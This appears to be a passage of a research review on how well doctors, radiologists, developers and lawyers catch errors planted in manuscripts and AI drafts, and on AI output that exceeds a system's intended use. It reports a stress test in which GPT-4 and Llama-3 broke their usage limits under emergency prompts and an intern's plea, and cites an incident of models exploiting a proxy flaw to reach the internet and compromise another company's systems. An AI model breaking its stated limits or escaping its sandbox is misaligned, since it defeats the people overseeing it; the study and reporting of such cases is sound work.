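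Several experiments have tested peer reviewers with manuscripts containing planted errors. In one, researchers wrote a fictitious manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors and sent it to 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The reviewers missed two thirds of the major errors, and many did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions. About 7% recommended accepting it.

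Godlee, Gale and Martyn, in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*, describe a similar experiment with a real paper. They took an article that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses with the authors' permission, and sent it to 420 people on the journal's list of reviewers. They received 221 reports. The median reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five.

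Godlee and her colleagues tested whether reviewers did better when they didn't know who had written the paper or when they had to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference. Another group received the paper in the journal's usual way, without knowing it was part of a study, and their performance did not differ significantly either. Knowing about the study apparently did not make the other reviewers much more thorough, although they may not have known that the paper contained planted errors.

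These experiments are useful because the researchers knew which errors were present. But the totals combine many kinds of error, and a reviewer who spots a flawed sample may still miss an overstated conclusion. Reviewers may also notice a weakness but leave it out of the report, perhaps because another one already justifies rejection. The experiments also give no false alarm rate, because nobody reviewed an unaltered version.

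Research on "spin" comes closer to testing whether reviewers notice unsupported causal claims. Yavchitz (2016) uses the term for misrepresentation of a study's findings, whether intentional or not. One team compared the manuscripts of 128 reports of non-randomised studies of treatments before and after peer review. The reports were published in BioMed Central's medical journals between 2011 and 2013. Reviewers identified 123 examples of spin across 70 of the reports, and the authors completely deleted 82 of those examples.

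The reviewers did much worse with the conclusions of the abstracts, the part that most readers see and that an AI summary is likely to draw on. In 97 of the 128 reports, the abstract's conclusion contained spin that the reviewers had not identified. In the other 31, they either caught the spin or had none to catch, so they caught it in at most 24% of the conclusions that contained it. In 19 reports they asked the authors to add spin, and in 11 of these the authors did.

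Spin also includes practices other than making causal claims, such as playing down harms. But in an analysis of the abstracts of 128 non-randomised studies, apparently the same ones, causal language was the most common type of spin and appeared in 68 abstracts (53%). Many of the conclusions that reviewers let through therefore probably contained an unsupported causal claim.

Olarte Parra and colleagues had access to *The BMJ*'s records, so they could also look at what happened during review. They examined the abstracts of 60 observational studies that the journal published in 2018 and classified 12 as inconsistent, usually because the stated aim was to study an association but the conclusion was causal. Eleven of the 12 were already inconsistent at submission. The published version of the other abstract replaced "impact" with "association" in the stated aim but kept statistical methods suited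 to estimating an effect. The researchers thought the change made the abstract less clear.

The researchers retrieved the submitted versions only of abstracts that were still inconsistent at publication. This excluded any that *The BMJ*'s reviewers had corrected, so the result doesn't show that reviewers caught almost nothing. The audits of fabricated references in published papers also exclude any that reviewers caught before publication.

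Reviewers may miss such claims partly because journals often don't ask them to look for them. In a survey in the same Peer Review Congress collection, 97% of editors of clinical journals rated criteria such as the validity of the data highly when deciding whether to accept a paper, but only 33% of their journals' reviewer forms included important criteria for judging a study's design. Lack of training may also contribute. Another study in the collection found that reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but only by a quarter of a standard deviation, and these reviewers may have differed in other ways. Researchers at *The BMJ* later ran a randomised trial to test whether training reviewers would help.

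### How overstated wording affects doctors

An overlooked overstatement matters more if it changes what the reader believes. Medical News Today describes an experiment that tested this with 300 oncologists. The researchers selected abstracts of randomised trials that used spin even though the main outcome showed no statistically significant benefit, and rewrote each one without the spin. Half of the oncologists read an original abstract and half read a rewritten one. Those who read an original rated the treatment as more beneficial.

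The evidence was the same for both groups, so the wording must have made the difference. This is the second kind of unsupported causal claim, in which the study failed to show an effect. A non-significant result doesn't prove that a treatment has no effect, but it doesn't justify claiming that it has one. The oncologists presumably knew how to read a trial result, but that did not fully protect them from being misled by the wording.

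The experiment measured belief, though, and the researchers did not ask the oncologists to look for faults. Some might have objected to the wording if they had been told to look for exaggerated claims, as a newsletter editor might be. But the result is a reason to be wary of reviewers who read an AI draft for its content before checking it, because the wording may already have influenced them.

### Where experts disagree

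To test whether reviewers notice unsupported causal claims, someone has to decide which claims are unsupported. That depends on how strong a claim the sentence makes and how strong a claim the evidence supports, and experts disagree about both.

Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, screened 1,170 articles from 18 prominent health journals and studied the words used to link an exposure, such as coffee, to an outcome. They had raters judge how strongly each word implied causation. The most common linking word in the abstracts was "associate", which authors normally use to avoid making a causal claim, but more than half of the raters thought "association" carried at least some causal implication. Ratings of other words varied widely too.

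This makes it harder to write unambiguous test items. "Coffee is associated with less liver disease" looks like the correct version of the newsletter's sentence, but some experts would agree with a reviewer who flagged it.

In Haber, Smith and colleagues' earlier study of academic and media articles, two raters of the same text chose the same category of causal strength in 47% of cases and came within one category of each other in 93%. If one rater's answers were the key to a test, the other would get about half of the items wrong, even though the two seldom disagreed by much. By contrast, the coders who worked with Peters and Chin-Yee agreed well, with kappa values between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They were mostly coding grammar, such as whether a verb was in the present tense, which leaves less room for interpretation than causal strength.

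Journals and researchers also disagree over whether an observational study can ever justify a causal claim. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* reports that *JAMA* allows causal language only for randomised trials and that the *New England Journal of Medicine* does not allow it for observational studies. Olarte Parra and colleagues disagree with such rules, pointing out that a randomised trial may be unethical, impossible or too short to reveal long-term harms. They argue that modern statistical methods can support a causal conclusion if researchers are open about their assumptions.

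Olarte Parra and colleagues also argue that avoiding causal words only hides what researchers were trying to find out. In their sample, 19 abstracts made no causal claims, but 11 of the full articles suggested a causal aim, for example by discussing whether confounding remained or whether the effect was biologically plausible. Under *JAMA*'s rule, a reviewer should flag "coffee reduces liver disease" if the study was observational, but on their view the reviewer would first need to know how the researchers had dealt with alcohol use and other possible confounders.

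An organisation can settle this for its own purposes by choosing a rule and telling reviewers what it is. The rule would make the answers consistent, but a reviewer could pass by applying it without understanding confounding. Alternatively, the organisation could use only test items on which experts agree, such as an unqualified claim that one thing "prevents" another, based on a single survey. A good score on those items would be meaningful, but it would be weak evidence of how reviewers handle contested cases, which may be the ones that cause trouble at work.

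### From manuscripts to AI drafts

The studies of peer review could overestimate or underestimate how well reviewers of AI drafts perform. A peer reviewer has the whole manuscript, including a description of the methods, and usually knows the field. Someone who checks a newsletter may see only the sentence about coffee, and so be unable to tell that the researchers never assigned anyone to drink it. Such a reviewer would probably miss more than the peer reviewers did.

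The cautious wording of AI summaries may also make unsupported causal claims harder to notice. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the overgeneralised claims often came with words such as "suggests" or "may". A reviewer who reads "The study suggests that coffee may reduce liver disease" might take the caution as a sign that somebody has already weighed the evidence, but the claim is still causal.

On the other hand, the task can be much easier than peer review. Peer reviewers have to assess a whole manuscript with no correct version to compare it with. A reviewer of an AI summary can compare one paragraph with the abstract and look for changed verbs, missing qualifiers and new advice. The organisation can ask for this check, which the journals mostly did not do on their forms. If reviewers have the source and know what to look for, they might well catch more than a quarter of the overstatements.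 They lose this advantage when the source itself is overstated, and they will probably have less time and less knowledge of the field than the peer reviewers who let it through.

It is also hard to predict how reviewers will respond to knowing that the writer is a machine. Some may read an AI draft with more suspicion than a colleague's manuscript, while others may defer to it. The mixed results from the education experts who revised wrong scores don't settle this, because marking student work is not much like judging a causal claim. Testing this directly would require giving reviewers the same overstated summary, sometimes labelled as AI-written and sometimes as human-written.

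## Do reviewers notice output that goes beyond the system's intended use?

A draft can cite real studies and describe them accurately but still contain something the system wasn't approved to write, such as the advice about Nurse 14. How often reviewers notice this is largely unknown. Of the two most relevant experiments, one tested whether language models stay within stated limits but involved no reviewers, and the other tested how well people check an AI agent's work, but with a different kind of error.

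### Who decides what a system is for

The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name.

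In US medical device regulations, "intended uses" refers to the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling (eCFR, *§ 801.4 Meaning of intended uses*). Evidence of that intent can come from labels, advertisements, the product's design or the way a firm distributes it.

Drug developers work with a narrower idea, the "context of use", which Mondaq's *FDA Publishes Its First Draft Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence* defines as the model's specific role and scope in addressing a question of interest. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) announced draft guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on judging whether an AI model is credible for a particular context of use. A model could be credible for estimating how many patients a trial will recruit but not for deciding who may join it.

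The two legal definitions depend on the supplier's intended use, which may be much broader than the use a hospital has approved. The AI Act recognises general-purpose systems, which can serve a variety of purposes, and their suppliers may rule out very few uses. If the hospital wants to use such a system only for summaries, it has to write down that limit itself. The reviewer then needs the hospital's statement as well as the supplier's instructions.

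Using a system regularly for an unapproved purpose doesn't make that purpose approved. Under the US rule, a firm doesn't intend an unapproved use of its approved device just because it knows clinicians use it that way. A hospital would be wise to treat its own limits the same way. Even if managers have relied for months on the system's advice about individual nurses, the hospital still hasn't approved that use.

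### Why correct output can be a failure

An approval covers only what somebody has checked. If the hospital approved its system after comparing 200 summaries with the original articles, the manager has some reason to trust the next summary, but the comparison doesn't show how well the system judges whether a nurse is fit for night duty. The advice about Nurse 14 may be right, but nobody knows how often such advice is wrong. The hospital also hasn't decided who is responsible for it or how the nurse could challenge it. The manager should strike it out even if she agrees with it. If the hospital finds such advice useful, it can test the system on that task and extend the approval.

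Output can exceed the intended use in at least three ways. The examples are invented.

| Form | Approved use | What goes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Different task | Turning recorded consultations into notes | The note proposes a diagnosis that the doctor never mentioned |
| Different population or data | Answering doctors' questions about drug doses for adults | The system gives a dose for a six-year-old |
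| Different weight | Drafting background reading for a purchasing committee | The committee chooses a supplier on the strength of the draft alone |

A change of task can be hard to notice because the subject stays the same. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute, the physician Gary Weissman contrasts asking "What is pneumonia?" with asking how to treat this pneumonia in this person now. He thinks language models might answer the general question well but can't safely be used for the individual one. In mental health, *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) describes people using general language models for conversations that resemble therapy, without the oversight that regulators apply to medical products.

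When a system is used for people outside its approved population, there is often a visible clue, such as a child's age, but the clue helps only reviewers who know that the approval is limited to adults.

The text of a draft may not show how much weight its readers will give it. The purchasing draft is the same whether the committee uses it as background or as the whole case for a supplier, so someone who checks it beforehand can't find the problem unless they know how the committee will use it. A test of reviewers would therefore have to state what each draft is for. The AI Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour.

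### When a note-taking tool starts to advise

AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note, show how gradually a task can change from documentation to diagnosis. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025) gives the example of Nuance DAX Copilot, which automatically produces documentation within the Epic health record system. Clinical notes commonly end with an assessment and a plan. A scribe that writes "likely pneumonia" is recording the doctor's diagnosis if the doctor said "this looks like pneumonia" during the consultation, but adding a new diagnosis if the doctor said nothing of the kind.

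The note's wording is the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to compare it with the consultation. This may be easy for a doctor who checks the note straight away, but it is harder for one who signs twenty notes at the end of the day. A colleague who wasn't in the room would need the recording.

The difference can also affect how regulators classify the product. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, list both note-taking and diagnosis among the medical applications of language models. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* explains that an application can escape device regulation if its developers did not intend it for medical purposes or to replace clinical judgement. A scribe that proposes diagnoses has a weaker claim to that exemption than one that only records them. Suppliers can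 also add functions in an update, and a reviewer who learned the limits of an earlier version may not know whether the hospital has approved the new functions.

### Whether language models stay within stated limits

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep two models within the limits for unregulated clinical decision support. Under US law, software that supports clinical decisions counts as a medical device if it gives a specific directive about diagnosis or treatment, or if the clinician can't independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA guidance that the researchers used also counted support in an emergency as a device function, because the clinician has no time for such a review.

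The researchers used 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it as a device, and that it must not replace or direct a professional's judgement. They specifically told it not to give directives in time-critical emergencies. In a second version of the instructions, they added 48 examples of device and non-device functions copied from the guidance.

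Each model first received a question about preventive care, then one about an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose. The last message was a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. The researchers ran each of the five scenarios five times, so each percentage below is out of 25 responses.

| Share of responses with device-like advice | GPT-4, instructions only | GPT-4, with 48 examples | Llama-3, instructions only | Llama-3, with 48 examples |
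|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

A plain question about an emergency made GPT-4 break its instructions every time. The examples did not change the overall rate, but they may have made Llama-3 more responsive to the intern's plea. The zeros for preventive care count only the final text, so they exclude four cases in which Llama-3 began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal.

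Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which would make them examples of correct output that goes beyond the system's intended use. But their table lists "give aspirin" among Llama-3's recommendations for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin is not a standard treatment for anaphylaxis or opioid overdose, and doctors normally rule out bleeding before giving it for a suspected stroke. Many of the other suggestions were sound, such as naloxone for an opioid overdose, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that advice beyond the intended use is otherwise correct.

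Newer models have replaced the two tested, and other instructions might have worked better, so the rates don't show how often current systems exceed their limits. The researchers scored the output themselves and did not test whether a doctor would have noticed anything wrong.

The regulatory limit also changed in January 2026, when the FDA issued a new version of its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to National Law Review, the FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health professional. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the agency removed its discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions as factors. Other commentators see a smaller change. Chen (2026), in *FDA Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guide*, describes a "refined approach" to time-critical decisions, and Covington's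 *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that many existing policies remain.

Some of the responses that Weissman and colleagues counted might therefore be acceptable to the FDA today, though they would still break the researchers' instructions. In a test of reviewers, revising the statement of intended use can likewise make a faulty test item acceptable, so whoever writes the answer key has to record which version of the statement it follows.

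### Why reviewers are badly placed to notice

To notice that output goes beyond the system's intended use, a reviewer usually needs information that isn't in the draft. Under the AI Act's definition, the intended purpose may be spread across instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider writes the instructions for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), and a manager who checks drafts may never receive them. A reviewer can suspect an odd reference or a bold causal claim from the text alone, but advice reads the same whether or not a hospital has approved the system to give it.

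Models could help by adding a warning when their output moves into another task, but they seem to do this less than they used to. A study summarised by EMARKETER, and not yet peer reviewed at the time, found that 26% of models' responses to medical questions included a medical disclaimer in 2022, compared with 1% in 2025. Advice to see a doctor didn't count as a disclaimer. Developers of general-purpose models state that people should not use them for clinical decisions, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but a reviewer can't tell from such a general notice which paragraph goes beyond the intended use.

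The extra output is also often useful. A proposed diagnosis can save a doctor time or serve as a second opinion, whereas an invented reference has no value once the reviewer has identified it. In an emergency, a model that suggests naloxone for an overdose may do more good than one that keeps to its instructions. A reviewer who deletes such advice loses its benefit and may have to justify the deletion to colleagues who wanted it. Some reviewers will probably notice that the system has gone further than usual and welcome it.

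This is partly a reason to reconsider narrow limits. Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators could authorise language models for "generalized" decision support instead of one use at a time. Weissman said in his interview that this would probably be easier than confining a model to a single use, but that nobody yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad scope. Until an organisation has evidence for the broader use, its reviewers have to apply the narrower limits.

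### What a usable statement of limits contains

Reviewers need a statement of the system's intended use that is specific enough to compare with a draft. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, based on 113 published sources and interviews with 18 specialists. The framework's first step is to write a statement of context and risk that covers nine topics. The table applies these topics to the hospital's summary system, using invented entries.

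| Element | Entry for the hospital's system |
|---|---|
| Intended users | Nurse managers |
| Workflow setting | Preparing for the monthly staffing meeting |
| Objectives | Summarise published research and the hospital's survey results |
| Permitted data sources | Published articles; survey totals for each ward |
| Adjacent systems | None; the system has no access to the duty rota |
| Decisions influenced | Which topics the meeting discusses |
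| Prohibited actions | Assessing an individual member of staff or recommending action about one |
| Escalation points | Send any draft that identifies a nurse to the head of nursing |
| Assumed human oversight | A manager compares each draft with this statement before sharing it |

With this page beside her, the manager can find three problems with the advice about Nurse 14. It recommends action about an individual, draws on one person's survey answers, and concerns a decision that the system should not influence. The listed objectives matter as much as the prohibitions, because nobody can list every unwanted task in advance. For example, a budget forecast in a draft would not be covered by any prohibition, but it would fall outside the objectives.

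Vague terms would undo much of this benefit. Weissman points out in his interview that nobody has clearly defined "time-critical emergency" or what it takes to understand the basis for a recommendation. Two careful reviewers could interpret such a limit differently, as experts do with causal language.

Burugupalli and colleagues also give each use a risk score, which helps to explain why a change of task or weight matters:

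R = A × M(reversibility) × M(transparency) × M(patient impact)

A is a base score from 1 to 10 that rises with the system's autonomy. Summarising scores 2, recommending scores 5, and carrying out approved actions scores 7. The multipliers start at 1 and increase when output is harder to undo, harder to explain or more likely to affect patients. In one worked case, a system ranks possible sites for a clinical trial and people make the final choice. Its score is 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1, or 6.9, which counts as moderate risk. If staff began opening sites straight from the list, the reversibility multiplier might rise to 1.5. The score would then be 10.3, which counts as high risk, although the list had not changed.

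The numbers deserve little weight because the researchers chose the multipliers for illustration, and three of their four cases dropped to a lower risk category when they tried a more compressed set. Several of the researchers also work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or IQVIA, which could benefit from an accepted way to validate such systems. The researchers didn't test whether reviewers catch more when they have a written statement, but the argument for providing one is that reviewers without it have to guess.

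### Agents that act

An AI agent can exceed its intended use through its actions, such as placing an order or changing a record, as well as through what it writes, so its user has to check both a log of actions and the final answer. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how well people do this with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. They ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company.

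In the first study, participants used the agent for three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer.

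The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

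The third study compared the standard log with a new interface that linked requirements and assumptions to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with each interface, half of them wrong, and had about five minutes per answer. The published accuracy figures imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. They found errors faster with the new one, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

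These participants knew their job was to judge the answer, and they could search the web freely. Several wanted a quicker way to check because they wouldn't work this hard in everyday use. The detection rate may therefore be lower than 54% in ordinary work, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

The study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues doesn't show how often people notice an agent exceeding its intended use. The errors it describes were wrong answers, incomplete lists and unstated assumptions, not actions beyond the request. The nearest parallel was in the aquarium task, where the agent assumed, without telling the user, that the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the system asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In another task, a participant believed a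 log that listed three items added to a food order when the basket contained only two. Such a log could presumably also omit an action that nobody requested.

Organisations can prevent some unwanted actions without relying on anyone to notice them. Magentic-UI requires the user's approval before an action that can't be undone. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's permissions and network access in ways that don't depend on the model following instructions. Technical limits can also fail, so they need testing. Burugupalli and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's models, during an internal test, exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internally hosted proxy, a server that relays network traffic. The models used the flaw to reach the internet and then compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

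Such limits also work better for actions than for text. If the hospital's system has no access to the duty rota, it can't take Nurse 14 off night shifts. But the access it needs to write a summary also lets it write advice about her, so the hospital still depends on the manager to notice that advice.

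## How often do professionals miss errors planted in AI drafts and advice?

In the experiment closest to the everyday review of AI drafts, doctors missed about two thirds of the planted errors. Detection rates in other experiments ranged from half to nearly nine in ten, but the tasks were very different, and some experiments counted wrong decisions instead of missed errors. None planted a fabricated reference, an unsupported causal claim or advice beyond the system's intended use. They can still help show what makes an error easy or hard to catch.

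### Draft replies to patients

Some health systems use language models to draft replies to the messages that patients send through an online portal. Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors correct such drafts before sending them, in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). As PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes it, 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington took part in a simulation. Each worked through 18 patient messages with AI drafts, and four of the drafts contained an error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four, which would probably have required different checks:

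| Planted error | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medication | Reading the draft closely |
| Outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowing the current guidance or looking it up |
| Failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Thinking through the patient's message independently of the draft |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, treated as a stomach bug | The same |

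The researchers checked whether each physician's edits removed the errors before the physician "sent" the replies. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Only one physician addressed all four errors.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, so another four to eight edited it but left the error in. An organisation that judges its review step by how often staff edit drafts would count those flawed edits as successful reviews.

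Scoring by edits is practical because it measures what would have reached the patient, but it doesn't always show whether the physician noticed the error. A physician who deleted the vaccination advice just to shorten the reply would presumably get credit for catching it, while one who saw the typo and thought it harmless would not. The 14 sound drafts could in principle have provided a false alarm rate, but physicians also edit sound drafts for tone or detail, and those edits aren't false alarms. Neither PcMED Project nor Medical Economics gives a false alarm rate.

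After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. All but one had just sent at least one faulty reply, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent one. Their opinion of the drafts was evidently a poor indicator of how well they had checked them.

Biro and colleagues suggest several reasons for the misses, including automation bias, overwork and failing to consider other diagnoses once the draft has offered a plausible one. The experiment can't separate these. It also can't show how many physicians would have overlooked the ketoacidosis without a draft, because all of them worked from AI drafts. With only 20 physicians and four errors, the two-thirds figure is imprecise, and the difference between 13 and 15 misses means very little.

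The two missed emergencies resemble errors that language models make. In a simulation with 100 cancer patients, summarised in Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, 7.7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a safety risk if sent unedited. The faults tended to come from misjudging how urgent a situation was rather than from wrong medical facts. Doctors' replies written with the drafts also differed in content from those they wrote alone, which the researchers took as a sign of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first.

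In real clinics, though, staff can ignore a draft and write their own reply, and they usually do. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* that staff used 12% to 20% of the drafts in several live trials, and 36% in one follow-up. In one of those trials, clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts.

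The miss rate from the simulation therefore applies, at best, to the drafts that clinicians decide to use. If clinicians mostly discard the faulty drafts, far fewer than two thirds of those drafts would reach patients. But they may discard drafts for being too long or effusive and keep a concise one that overlooks an emergency. Low use alone can't show which happens.

### Wrong advice and wrong decisions

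Reviewers may also receive a machine's advice and then make the decision themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories in BI-RADS, a standard system for classifying breast imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that was said to come from an AI system but did not. The suggestions contained no generated text.

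The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes below come from a 2023 press release by the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

| Experience | Radiologists | Right category after a correct suggestion | Right category after a wrong suggestion |
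|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the same radiologists would have done without one.

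The right-hand column reflects whether radiologists chose the correct category, so it is not a detection rate. Suppose the correct category is 2 and the suggestion is 4. A radiologist who answers 3 has noticed that something is wrong with the suggestion but still counts as wrong. Another might ignore the suggestion, answer 2 from the image alone, and count as right without having detected an error. To measure detection, the researchers would have had to ask whether each suggestion was right and what was wrong with it.

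Some of the missing information can be worked out, because a radiologist who gave the wrong category after a correct suggestion must have rejected it. The inexperienced group rejected 20.3% of correct suggestions and at least 19.8% of wrong ones, the share for which they reached the right category. They may also have replaced some wrong suggestions with another wrong category, but the figures provide little evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. The five very experienced radiologists rejected 17.7% of correct suggestions and at least 45.5% of wrong ones, so they could clearly tell good advice from bad to some extent.

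Reviewers can also make wrong decisions because they don't look at the evidence. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Some may never have noticed the evidence that contradicted the AI, in which case better judgement about when to overrule it would not have helped.

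Final decisions are even harder to interpret when the reviewer edits a whole report. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had one radiologist and two trainees report on 20 chest scans, starting from either a simulated AI draft or a standard template for a normal scan. Half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors. An independent radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports and found 0.27 per report with AI drafts and 0.38 with the template, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median reporting time was 435 seconds with AI drafts and 573 with the template.

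This result is encouraging for the drafts, but it isn't a detection rate. An average of 0.27 means about eight errors in 30 reports, and each could be a planted error the reader left in or something the reader overlooked on the scan. The template also starts with errors, because it lists everything as normal and is wrong about every abnormal finding until the reader changes it. With three readers, the experiment could have missed a considerable difference. Four of the researchers work part-time for a company that develops AI for radiology.

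Sánchez (2026) reviews this kind of research in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs. The same caution applies to trials such as those by Qazi and colleagues, in which doctors with AI training received wrong advice from a language model. Sánchez also describes a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. This result is compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues, because a system can improve results overall while making its users worse at the cases it gets wrong, which are the cases that matter in a test of reviewers.

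### When finding errors is the whole task

Radiologists did much better when their only job was to find the errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises an experiment in which Gertz and colleagues planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions in a set of 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, attending radiologists and trainees caught 80.0%, and GPT-4 caught 82.7%. The fastest person took 25.1 seconds per report.

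Many errors of this kind can be detected from the text alone. If a report describes a fracture of the left wrist and its conclusion mentions the right wrist, a reader can tell that one of them is wrong without seeing the image. If both passages mention the right wrist but the fracture is in the left, only the image would reveal the error. A reviewer could therefore catch most contradictions within the text and still miss every error that can only be found by checking the image.

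In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) removed that difficulty by giving reviewers the correct version. They had a language model rewrite each of 100 CT scan reports three times and plant zero to seven errors in each version. Each rewritten report went to two of four radiologists, who independently compared it with the original and recorded every error they found. The radiologists didn't know which errors the model had planted.

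The radiologists recorded more errors when more were planted, and their counts averaged between 70% and 84% of the number planted. These percentages compare totals, so the share of planted errors found could be lower. A radiologist who missed a planted error but objected to some other change in the wording would still add one to the count.

The radiologists also disagreed with the researchers about which errors mattered. The researchers meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the 1,582 errors they recorded as likely to change a patient's treatment or follow-up. Some of the rest may have been unplanned differences in wording. Even so, an acceptance test that scores only "serious" errors can't assume an error is serious because the person who planted it meant it to be.

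*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) gives a lower rate for software. Developers who reviewed code without help found a median of 50% of the planted problems. When developers started from an automated review that already reported 42% of the problems on average, the median in their final reviews was again 50%, so they added very little to the list they had received. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes what is probably the same experiment, and adds that developers given the automated reviews found more minor problems, but did not find more of the serious ones or save any time.

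This test used AI-written code reviews, so it doesn't show how well people check AI-written code. It does suggest a risk in giving reviewers a list of suspicious references, as the conferences do. Reviewers may confirm the references on the list and stop looking for ones the software missed. The list would still be worthwhile if the software found much more than reviewers would alone. The automated code reviews did not find much more than human reviewers did alone.

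### Law and finance

Courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing invented citations, but nobody seems to have measured how well lawyers catch errors in AI drafts. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that to rely on a tool sensibly, people need to know how often it fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the failure. According to Williams, research on legal AI has measured only how often tools fail, and only for particular tools at one point in time. New York's court rules nevertheless depend on reviewers catching failures, because they treat careful human review as sufficient protection.

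In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, using types of error found in real court filings. They tested AI models, not human reviewers, on these excerpts. GPT-5, running as an agent with search, caught 84.4% of the errors with an F1 score of 55.0%. If both figures cover the same excerpts, only about 41% of its flags were correct. A law firm could give some of these excerpts to its own reviewers to get a human detection rate for comparison.

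The best available evidence on lawyers comes from interviews. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), some public defenders said that misleading summaries and wrong interpretations were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One described legal research tools that cite real cases for principles those cases do not contain. These are the lawyers' impressions of their own work, and they can't report errors they never noticed. But their account is consistent with what Zhao and colleagues suspect about scientific references.

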